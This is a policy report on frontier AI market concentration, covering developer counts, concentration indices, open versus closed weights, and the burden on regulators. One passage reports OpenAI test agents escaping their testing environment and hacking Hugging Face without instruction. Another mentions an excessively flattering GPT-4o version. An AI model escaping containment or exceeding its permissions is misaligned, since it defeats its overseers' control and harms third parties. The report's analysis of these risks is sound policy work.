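# How market concentration in frontier AI affects regulation and the risk of misuse

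## What are concentration, regulability and misuse risk, and how might they be linked?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write text and software, answer questions, analyse data and carry out long tasks by operating other programs. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In the first and most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce each error. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

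A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The clearest cases in 2026 are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China are some way behind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves "frontier" for highly capable models that could also pose severe risks to public safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the model be particularly capable. The looser definition suits this report better because people disagree about how dangerous the models are.

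Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs much less, and Anderljung and colleagues infer that many more people could afford to misuse a frontier model than could afford to create one. The high cost of training keeps the number of developers small. It also makes a copy of the finished weights worth far more than anything most recipients could build themselves.

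### Three terms

Concentration is the degree to which a few developers hold most of the frontier capability, sales or computing power. In sales, three providers account for roughly 88% of the requests that software in use at US enterprises sends to AI models, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, so he has a stake in this claim. Sales, capability and computing power need not go together, since a company can keep its customers for a good while after a rival overtakes its best model.

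Regulability is how far a government can identify developers, observe what they do and change their behaviour without too much expense or difficulty. In *The Limits in Open Code*, the legal scholar Lessig (1999) argued that a government's power over software depends partly on who controls the code. His example was Netscape, a browser company that had opened its source code. The French government wanted Netscape to alter SSL, the standard that encrypts web transactions, so that the state could decrypt them. Netscape reportedly replied that it could do very little. Even if it had built a French version, programmers could have seen the change in the code and removed it. If the code had been closed, the change would have been hard for users to detect and harder to remove, and the government would have needed to persuade only one company.

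The parallel with AI is imperfect, since nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. But Lessig's point about removing unwanted restrictions still applies, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model until a restriction disappears. Netscape was a single, well-known firm that France could easily identify, so France's difficulty came entirely from the openness of the code.

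Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The disclosure does not establish that anyone came close to a weapon, but it does show the elements of misuse, which are a user with a purpose and a model that serves as the tool.

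Misuse by people is different from a model acting against its developer's intent. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing a group of agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a task through many steps. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the agents escaped their testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. No malicious customer had told them to do this. Bengio and colleagues classify the first kind of event as malicious use and the second as malfunction, though the line can blur when a careless user gives an agent a vague and aggressive task. The distinction matters for arguments about market structure because the Hugging Face incident could still have happened with only one developer, closed weights and no ill-intentioned customers.

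Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts and limiting access. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools, models and information already pose.

### What a developer can release

A developer can give outsiders five different things.

- A paper describes the model's design, training and test results, and a reader with enough computers, data and skill can try to build something similar.
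- Code spares the recipient some of the engineering: training code repeats the procedure that produced the model, while inference code only runs a model that the recipient already has.
- Data lets the recipient train another model on the same material, or search it for what the original may have learned.
- Weights let the recipient run the model on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.
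- Access through a service lets the recipient send requests and read the answers, for as long as the developer allows it.

A closed model's weights stay with its developer, so others can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of either kind may publish or withhold the recipe, which is the knowledge another team would need to train a similar model: its architecture, data preparation, training steps, settings and code.

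Bengio and colleagues class most downloadable models as open-weight rather than "open source", as they are often called, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Meta, for example, released its Llama models with inference code and a restrictive licence. BigScience, a research collaboration, released BLOOM's weights, data and code, but also limited how the model could be used. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: wholly internal, staged, hosted application, programming interface, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and argues that the benefits and risks depend on which components are released together.

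Two opposite combinations show why. Researchers at Google Brain published the Transformer, the architecture on which today's language models rest, and everyone who adopted it still had to pay for their own training. A company that publishes weights but no recipe does the reverse: recipients get a working model almost free and learn much less about how to make the next one. (What a recipe is worth in practice is a question of its own.)

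Developers can also correct problems more easily in a model they offer as a service than in one whose weights they have released. The operator of a service can suspend an account or repair a fault for every user at once, but a developer cannot recall released weights. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Weights can also spread further than the developer intended. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week users had posted the files on several websites. Even when a model is available only as a service, others can train their own model on its outputs, which is known as distillation. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model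 to retrain LLaMA as an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

### Two claims

Much of the debate about market structure and AI safety rests on two causal claims. The oversight claim is that having fewer developers makes oversight easier. The spread claim is that wider publication gives more people access to dangerous capabilities.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, attribute to AI safety researchers the claim that a concentrated market is easier to oversee, and several proposals for regulation rely on it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which considers a regime where developers need official approval for their models, gives the most detailed reasoning. It argues that each additional firm brings more sites to inspect and more varied designs to understand, which makes scrutiny of any one project less reliable. When few projects run at once,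 a regulator needs fewer scarce experts and can finish each review sooner. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects the same benefits where developers must submit a structured argument that their system is safe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a small industry makes it possible to regulate frontier development without a massive near-term increase in state capacity.

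*From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds a point about the size of firms rather than their number. Companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions can cope with broadly worded rules whose exact demands become clear only over time, but a small firm might not survive the uncertainty.

These points mostly concern whether a government can identify and observe developers. It is less clear whether it can change what they do. Vipra and Korinek warn that a concentrated market raises the financial stakes for each company, which encourages lobbying and leads to regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the companies they cover. If they are right, a government could easily identify a small number of developers but struggle to change their behavior. Whether concentration improves oversight therefore depends on whether cheaper inspection outweighs stronger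 resistance from companies, and the number of firms is not enough to determine this.

The argument that misuse risk rises as models spread starts from the fact that a model costs far more to build than to run. Anderljung and colleagues describe a "proliferation problem" in which a model spreads because its developer releases it, another developer reproduces it, or someone steals it. Release is the quickest route because recipients don't have to train the model. They can also remove its safeguards, and because they run it on their own hardware, no company monitors how they use it.

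Giving more people access to a model does not automatically lead to more harm, though. Some of them have to want to do damage, and the model has to give them uplift, an increase in their ability to do harm beyond what they could manage with a search engine or an older model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that they also have to get past others who could stop them, such as fertiliser sellers or laboratories that synthesise DNA. Hardly anyone denies that publishing a model widens access, but people disagree about how much danger this adds, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

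### Four kinds of market

The oversight claim is about how many developers there are, and the spread claim is about what they publish. Combining these two factors gives four kinds of market, though real examples fit some of them only loosely.

| | Weights stay closed | Developers publish weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | 2023: GPT-4 leads for about a year, with Google and Anthropic behind it | Nearest case, 2023: Meta, one of a few very large firms in the field, publishes Llama 2 |
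| Many developers | Nearest case, 2020: DeepMind matches GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announces it | 2026: several Chinese developers, Meta and others publish capable models |

GPT-4 is a fairly clear example of a market with few leading companies and closed models. It topped a composite index of model capability for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model since has led for as long. Open models existed at the time, but Vipra and Korinek judged that they tended to lag behind the strongest commercial ones. Meta released Llama 2 for free research and commercial use in July 2023, but it too was behind the frontier, so it is not a pure example of a market with few leading companies and published models. That would require the two or three leading companies to publish their best models.

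Examples of many developers with closed models are also hard to find. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Anderljung and colleagues find signs that by December 2020 DeepMind had developed Gopher, which performed better on many tests. Neither company published its model's weights, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper. Two developers are not many, but the episode shows how their number can grow while the weights stay private. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021, so for about a year the public count of developers at that level was too low. Developers of closed models still compete hard. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes in the top model on Epoch's index since February 2024, though a change can be one company's model replacing another of its own.

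Many developers publish their models' weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all of which are Chinese. Amazon has since unveiled its first open-weight model (UA.News, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*).

The oversight claim depends on the number of developers (the rows), while the spread claim depends on whether model weights are open or closed (the columns). One can change without the other. After years of publishing Llama, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then released the smaller Muse Glimmer with open weights in August, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. The number of developers stayed the same throughout. Campaigners sometimes separate the two questions as well. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms,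 2026), written by an employee of a company that serves open-weight models, calls for a stop to frontier development and argues that this doesn't require banning open weights.

The claims are independent, but their causes can be connected. Published weights and recipes help newcomers start, so a move to the right-hand column may push the market downwards too. Capabilities also move between cells as they age. OpenAI's o1, a closed model, led Epoch's index for just over three months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which Bengio and colleagues describe as comparable to o1 on a number of benchmarks. The open-closed lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. During that lag, only a few closed developers may have the newest capability, even though last year's is already free to download.

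A market with few developers and closed weights looks the easiest to police. A regulator has a short list of companies, and each can monitor its users, cut them off and repair its model for everyone. But this market also gives those companies the most power, and a government that depends on three companies for its most capable AI may find it very hard to order one of them to stop. Solaiman describes the choice of how to release a model as a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks, and AI Frontiers warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone else rents essential technology from a few firms. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, accepts in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere. He also observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper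 rivals, which gives them a second reason to welcome strict rules. Advocates of open weights have their own interests too. NDTV notes that Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run the downloaded models.

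## How concentrated is frontier AI, and will it stay so?

Depending on the measure, frontier AI in 2026 has four, about seven, eight or 47 developers. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Only eight developers offered the best model available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier. Even eight overstates the number of highly capable developers, because a mediocre model can still be the best available at a low price.

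GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which does not take price into account, for roughly a year. In late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first with 159 points. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of it, and at least three more developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, all of them Chinese, had one within ten. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 156 to 167, so even the order of the top few models is uncertain.

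Counting developers by training size is harder, because Epoch AI has no estimate for most of the newest closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Training size is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Among models with an estimate, at least nine developers have passed 10²⁴ FLOP and at least four (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba) have passed 10²⁵. xAI's Grok 4 may have passed 10²⁶, but that figure is speculative. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is estimated at 9.7 × 10²⁴, so it would fall 3% short of the threshold for a rule that started at 10²⁵.

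### Market shares and the concentration index

A count gives a giant and a minnow the same weight, so economists usually look at market shares too. The standard summary is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, three equal firms score 3 × 33.33² ≈ 3,333, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

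Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. Suppose one firm has 55% of a market and nine others have 5% each. The index is then 55² + 9 × 5² = 3,250, close to the 3,333 for three equal firms. A regulator would have ten companies to inspect, though only one would have much power over the market.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The index can be calculated for computing power from these estimates.

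| Lab | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

Four and a half equal firms would produce the same index. The estimates are loose (Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but how the market is defined matters more. The table treats five labs as the whole market, while Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top labs. If the five together used half of it, each share would halve and their contribution to the index would fall to about 555.

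Concentration is higher when measured by sales. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a revision of Korinek and Vipra's 2023 paper, reports that OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google DeepMind 7%. These three firms contribute 2,470 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or 4,810 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as one supplier because Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The shares exclude Meta's Llama because a free model earns no revenue.

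More recent figures are incomplete. Fideres, an economic consultancy, estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together account for roughly 91% of usage in 2026, up from around 85% in 2025. Even if the three had equal shares, the index would be at least 2,760. Usage was becoming more concentrated while the number of developers was rising.

Firms' positions have shifted although the market is highly concentrated. At the end of 2023, Anthropic was too small to be listed separately in the spending figures. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025.

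### Layers and countries

Model developers are in the middle of the AI supply chain. They rely on firms that make chips and run data centres, and they supply firms that build applications. Harvard D3, a research institute, counts roughly 1,600 of these application firms.

| Layer | What the figures show | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | OECD |
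| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud services | Three providers had 74% of the world market in 2023 | OECD |
| Models | Eight developers offered the best model at some price in April 2026 | OECD |
| Applications | Roughly 1,600 firms | Harvard D3 |

The chip figure overstates concentration because it covers only graphics processors, which excludes the AI chips Google designs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips. Roughly 19% of the total is therefore outside the market that Nvidia dominates.

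The number of companies that can host a model, meaning run it for customers, depends on whether its weights are public. Anthropic decides which clouds may offer Claude, but anyone with enough hardware can offer Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. Epoch AI lists test results for a copy run by Fireworks, an independent host. Even a market with one developer could have dozens of hosts if the weights were public, each with its own customers and records of what they do.

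All seven developers in the ten-point band are American or Chinese, and the OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models also come from these two countries. Four of the seven developers are American. A short list of developers is less help to a government when all of them are abroad, as they are for France.

### The case for consolidation

The argument that the number of frontier developers will shrink comes from the theory of natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have applied the idea to AI, and *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) restates their case before arguing against it.

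Training a model costs the same however many questions it answers, and each answer is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as customers arrive. Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to serve its users. At those figures, one firm could supply the market for $6 billion. Two firms that split the customers, each with its own model, would spend $7 billion between them, and ten firms would spend $15 billion. If customers pay $10 billion in total, $5 billion is left after serving them, which covers the training costs of five firms at most.

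Competition makes recovering those costs harder. When two firms have similar models, each undercuts the other to gain customers until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, and neither recovers its training costs. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that, according to observers, AI prices were already close to this point. Low prices and large losses would also appear in a market that was consolidating, so they don't by themselves refute the natural-monopoly argument.

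Economies of scope, which Korinek and Vipra identify alongside economies of scale, also favour large firms. They arise when one company can make several products together more cheaply than separate companies could. A developer can adapt the same base model into a coding tool, a search assistant and a customer-service agent, and spread the cost of training it over all three.

User data could then widen a small lead. In Narechania's account, the developer of a popular model collects more records of what people ask and how they react to the answers. It trains on those records to improve the model, which attracts more users. Social networks similarly become more valuable as more people join.

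Investment also links the layers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic. According to ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, the US Federal Trade Commission found that such investments were in some sense tied to promises by the developers to spend money on the investors' cloud services. Korinek and Vipra also describe near-takeovers, such as Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI, in which Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

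### Are fixed costs really that high?

Goldstein and Salib answer that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. In the example above, two firms spend $7 billion where one would spend $6 billion, or 17% more. The market is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because one firm can serve it for less, but the extra cost is small enough for the benefits of competition to outweigh it.

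The $1 billion is probably much too low, though, because a developer's fixed costs include all the experiments that lead up to a model, as well as the final training run. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. It also expects OpenAI to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with about $8 billion for research and the same for serving users. A second firm that repeated all the research would therefore raise the total by about 50%.

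Whether frontier AI stays concentrated then depends largely on whether a rival has to repeat the leader's spending. Goldstein and Salib's central claim is that it does not. In their account, a fast follower uses the discoveries the leader paid for and builds something nearly as good some months later for far less.

They give two reasons. One is that training methods improve, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The other is that performance follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate is proportional to C⁻⁰·¹, where C is the computation used in training. To halve its errors, the leader then needs 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computation. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computation makes only 10⁰·¹ ≈ 1.26 times as many errors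 as the leader.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train and outperformed GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that the GPT-4 figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now reproduce V3 for the lower price.

Training compute gives a cleaner comparison than dollars. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴, about six times less. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about six in that time. The trend can therefore explain the whole saving, and V3 also scored seven points higher. Goldstein and Salib say that following the frontier is cheap at a delay of six months, but over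 six months the same trend saves only 40% of the compute.

A newer pair of models supports them better. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148 on the index against 150 for GPT-5, well within the margin of error, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about an eleventh as much computation. General progress in training accounts for only a small part of the reduction. The flattening curve and what followers learn from published recipes and distillation may explain more. The computation estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

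Broader evidence also shows followers catching up. In September 2023, GPT-4 was still well ahead. Korinek and Vipra report that a year later, 14 companies had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on people's comparisons of two models' answers rather than on a fixed test. Elon Musk's xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI's best model had only about a 52% chance of beating Google's best.

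Fourteen companies had reached the level of the original GPT-4, but that model was by then 18 months old. By the leaderboard's formula, the newest OpenAI model would have beaten it about two times in three. Only a handful of companies were close to the frontier at the time. The counts for 2026 are similar, with about four developers in front and many behind.

### User data and built environments

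The data argument has held up less well than the cost argument. Goldstein and Salib point out that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. Developers build virtual environments with hard problems whose answers a program can check, such as proving a theorem or fixing broken software. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Progress then depends on how many good environments the engineers can build, and users' conversations contribute little. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

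User data does not appear to be decisive. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users by February 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue grew more than sevenfold between a few months before that date and the months after it. Products also differ enough that customers use several, which makes it harder for one provider to take the whole market. In a survey described by Harvard D3, most respondents used more than one AI service.

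This doesn't remove all feedback. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data might matter again if models have to learn physical trades. They give the example of a model that trains as an electrician by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. The OECD lists another feedback loop as a risk: a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. A leader that kept such a model to itself would have an advantage that rivals couldn't get from published papers. Building environments and running millions of attempts also takes money and computing power, so the change in method may only replace one advantage of size with another.

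### Market power and innovation

Even if a few firms gain market power, Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that governments should fight it. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the Nobel Prize in 2025 for work on innovation. A company invests in a new product because it hopes to profit from it for a while. It has little reason to improve if it has no rivals, but it can't recover its investment if rivals copy the product immediately. Innovation is therefore highest when competition is between these extremes.

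Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near that point, with about four firms earning a premium that followers soon compete away. They therefore oppose treating AI like a utility, with one approved supplier and regulated prices, because nobody can predict which lines of research will succeed.

The price data partly fit their account. The OECD finds that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That price is per token, the fragment of text that developers charge for. Agents use far more tokens for each task, so a customer's total bill can rise while the price falls.

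Two limits of Goldstein and Salib's argument matter for the oversight claim. They deliberately leave out chips and cloud services, so they don't address the concern about investors who control several layers at once. They also define success as the absence of monopoly profits, which is compatible with very few firms. In one scenario they sketch for 2045, four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1% of it as profit. Four firms with equal market shares have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500. A regulator would have few companies to inspect, but each would have more revenue than most governments.

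### How far behind are open models?

Goldstein and Salib's argument holds only if followers are close behind the leading developers, but not too close. The best available measure of that distance is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, since open-weight developers put the most pressure on prices.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations.

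That rule favors open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher than the older leader's. When the best open and closed models available on the same day are compared, the gap averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier measurement by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of around seven points. Open models have improved about as fast as the best closed models but have not narrowed the gap.

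Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be larger than measured. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the best closed models may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number also hides differences between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A short lag also does not necessarily mean a small gap in capability. According to yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached on another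 index 3.4 months earlier. But that score was 51, and the best closed model had already reached 60.

How customers use open models may be better evidence of market power than either figure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite the attention it got. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. If that's right, closed developers now lose business to open models that are a few months behind. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes much further, claiming that open models have reached frontier performance and that training large models gives no lasting advantage. The first claim is hard to reconcile with an eight-point gap, and Anthropic's revenue since then is hard to reconcile with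 any quick collapse of the companies that train large models.

### Does scaling concentrate power anyway?

In a post on X in August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason to expect concentration. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him of wanting a future in which only Anthropic and the US government decide who gets powerful AI. Amodei wrote that AI by its structure "tends to concentrate power", whether or not governments regulate it. He pointed to the scaling laws, the regular relationship between computation and capability. He thought open weights help somewhat but mostly shift the concentration towards whoever has the most computing power.

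Even if everyone can download the best model for free, a company with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies as a company with a thousand chips, and can give each copy longer to work on a problem. That difference matters more as each copy becomes more useful.

Amodei has an interest here, since open weights compete with his company's models. Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, called Amodei's strategy regulatory capture and wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks objects to what Amodei wants governments to do, but this doesn't refute Amodei's claim about scaling, because the cost of chips could concentrate power even if Sacks is right about regulation.

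The ownership figures support the direction of change Amodei predicted more than his list of who would benefit. Five companies increased their share of AI computing power from 63% to 71% in under two years, while open models were widely available. But Amodei expected the main owners to be roughly the frontier labs, plus perhaps hardware providers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If open weights made models nearly free, the companies that own the hardware would gain first. Of the five largest owners, only Google and Meta have a frontier lab in the sense used in the table above.

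Goldstein and Salib start from scaling laws, as Amodei does, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Goldstein and Salib argue that because the curve flattens, a rival with a tenth of the computation is almost as good. Amodei emphasises that more computation keeps increasing capability. Both views could be right, for different uses. Someone who wants a contract summarised will be happy with a slightly older model at a tenth of the price. But in a race to find a software flaw or finish a discovery, someone with a slightly worse model may get nothing, and the owner of the larger computer wins. Concentration at the top will then depend on how much of AI's value lies in such races.

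Whether frontier AI stays concentrated will also depend on the supply of chips. So far the leading labs have been able to grow faster than the world's total stock of AI computing power, because others controlled so much of it. Epoch AI expects that the labs may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world can make, and annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion. A newcomer would then have to outbid an existing lab for computing capacity, and a cheaper training method would be only a limited help.

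## Are a few large developers easier to regulate than many?

To oversee frontier AI, a government has to identify the developers, inspect their work, judge whether it is safe enough, and enforce changes when it isn't. Anderljung and colleagues propose tools for each step. Developers would register with a regulator and report to it, experts from several sectors would write safety standards, and an authority would punish violations or issue licences. Having few developers makes some of these steps easier, but it may make enforcement harder.

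### Identifying developers and inspecting them

Developers are very easy to identify when they are few and large. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms that build frontier systems at five to ten. Spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips and electricity is hard to hide, so an official could identify most of these firms from the business news.

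With fifty developers, the law needs a test for which ones it covers, usually a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how open to dispute this test is. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or keep training a model after release, and the law has to specify which of this computation counts. A firm near the threshold has a reason to prefer whichever answer puts it below. Officials may then have to audit its training records before they have learned anything about safety. This dispute doesn't arise if every developer is ten times over the threshold.

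Even if regulators know which companies are developing frontier models, they may not know which models those companies have. DeepMind was already a well-known developer in 2020, but it did not disclose Gopher for about a year.

Inspection depends more directly on the number of developers. If a government employs 60 people who can test a frontier model properly, it can assign 12 to each of five developers, but an average of only 1.2 to each of fifty.

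A government with a fixed number of evaluators can review each developer more often when there are fewer of them. Suppose it has 60 evaluators and a thorough review takes six of them four months. They could complete 30 reviews a year, enough to review each of five developers six times a year, or each of fifty developers once every 20 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in less than a year, so at the slower rate many reviews would describe a model that its developer had already replaced. Reviewing fifty developers as often as five would take 600 evaluators. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that money alone could solve this, because technical competence and officials' attention are also scarce.

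A sensible regulator would assign more staff to the most capable developers. If only five of the fifty developers were near the frontier, it could send ten evaluators to each of them and leave ten people to watch the other 45. The staff needed would then depend much more on the number of highly capable developers than on the total number. But this works only while the other 45 remain well behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag between the best closed and open models at four months, which suggests that some of the 45 would soon have capabilities that had recently led the regulator to assign ten evaluators to a developer.

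A regulator's workload depends on the number of model versions as well as the number of firms. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. If five firms each updated weekly, they would produce 260 updates a year, and the 60 evaluators could spend less than three months of one person's time on each. Even a very concentrated industry can therefore produce new versions faster than a regulator can check them all.

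### Judging whether a model is safe enough

Several of the best-known proposals for frontier regulation assume that the regulator can study each developer closely. One is the safety case, a structured argument by the developer that its system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches an example in which the developer claims that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To support this, the developer argues that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, and supplies test results, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much better the model might get once people build tools around it. The developer has to write a new argument when further training goes beyond a stated margin.

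A regulator reviewing a safety case has to judge whether the tests would have found a dangerous ability if it were there, and whether the experts who chose the abilities to test left one out. Neither can be checked against a list. The paper describes this review as bespoke, subjective and demanding for the regulator. It lists a small number of covered developers among the conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules. It suggests that this condition currently holds, because frontier development takes so much money and computing power, but says it is uncertain whether that will continue.

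The case for regulating frontier AI through principles also depends partly on developers being large. *From Principles to Rules* uses driving to show how principles differ from rules. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a camera can enforce it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and somebody has to consider each driver's case. The chapter recommends that regulators begin with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", because nobody yet knows which precise measures work, and then move towards rules as good practice settles. This recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, including that developers are large enough to cope with legal uncertainty, as the handful of companies at the frontier are. If any of the assumptions fails, the chapter says, it may be better to rely more on rules.

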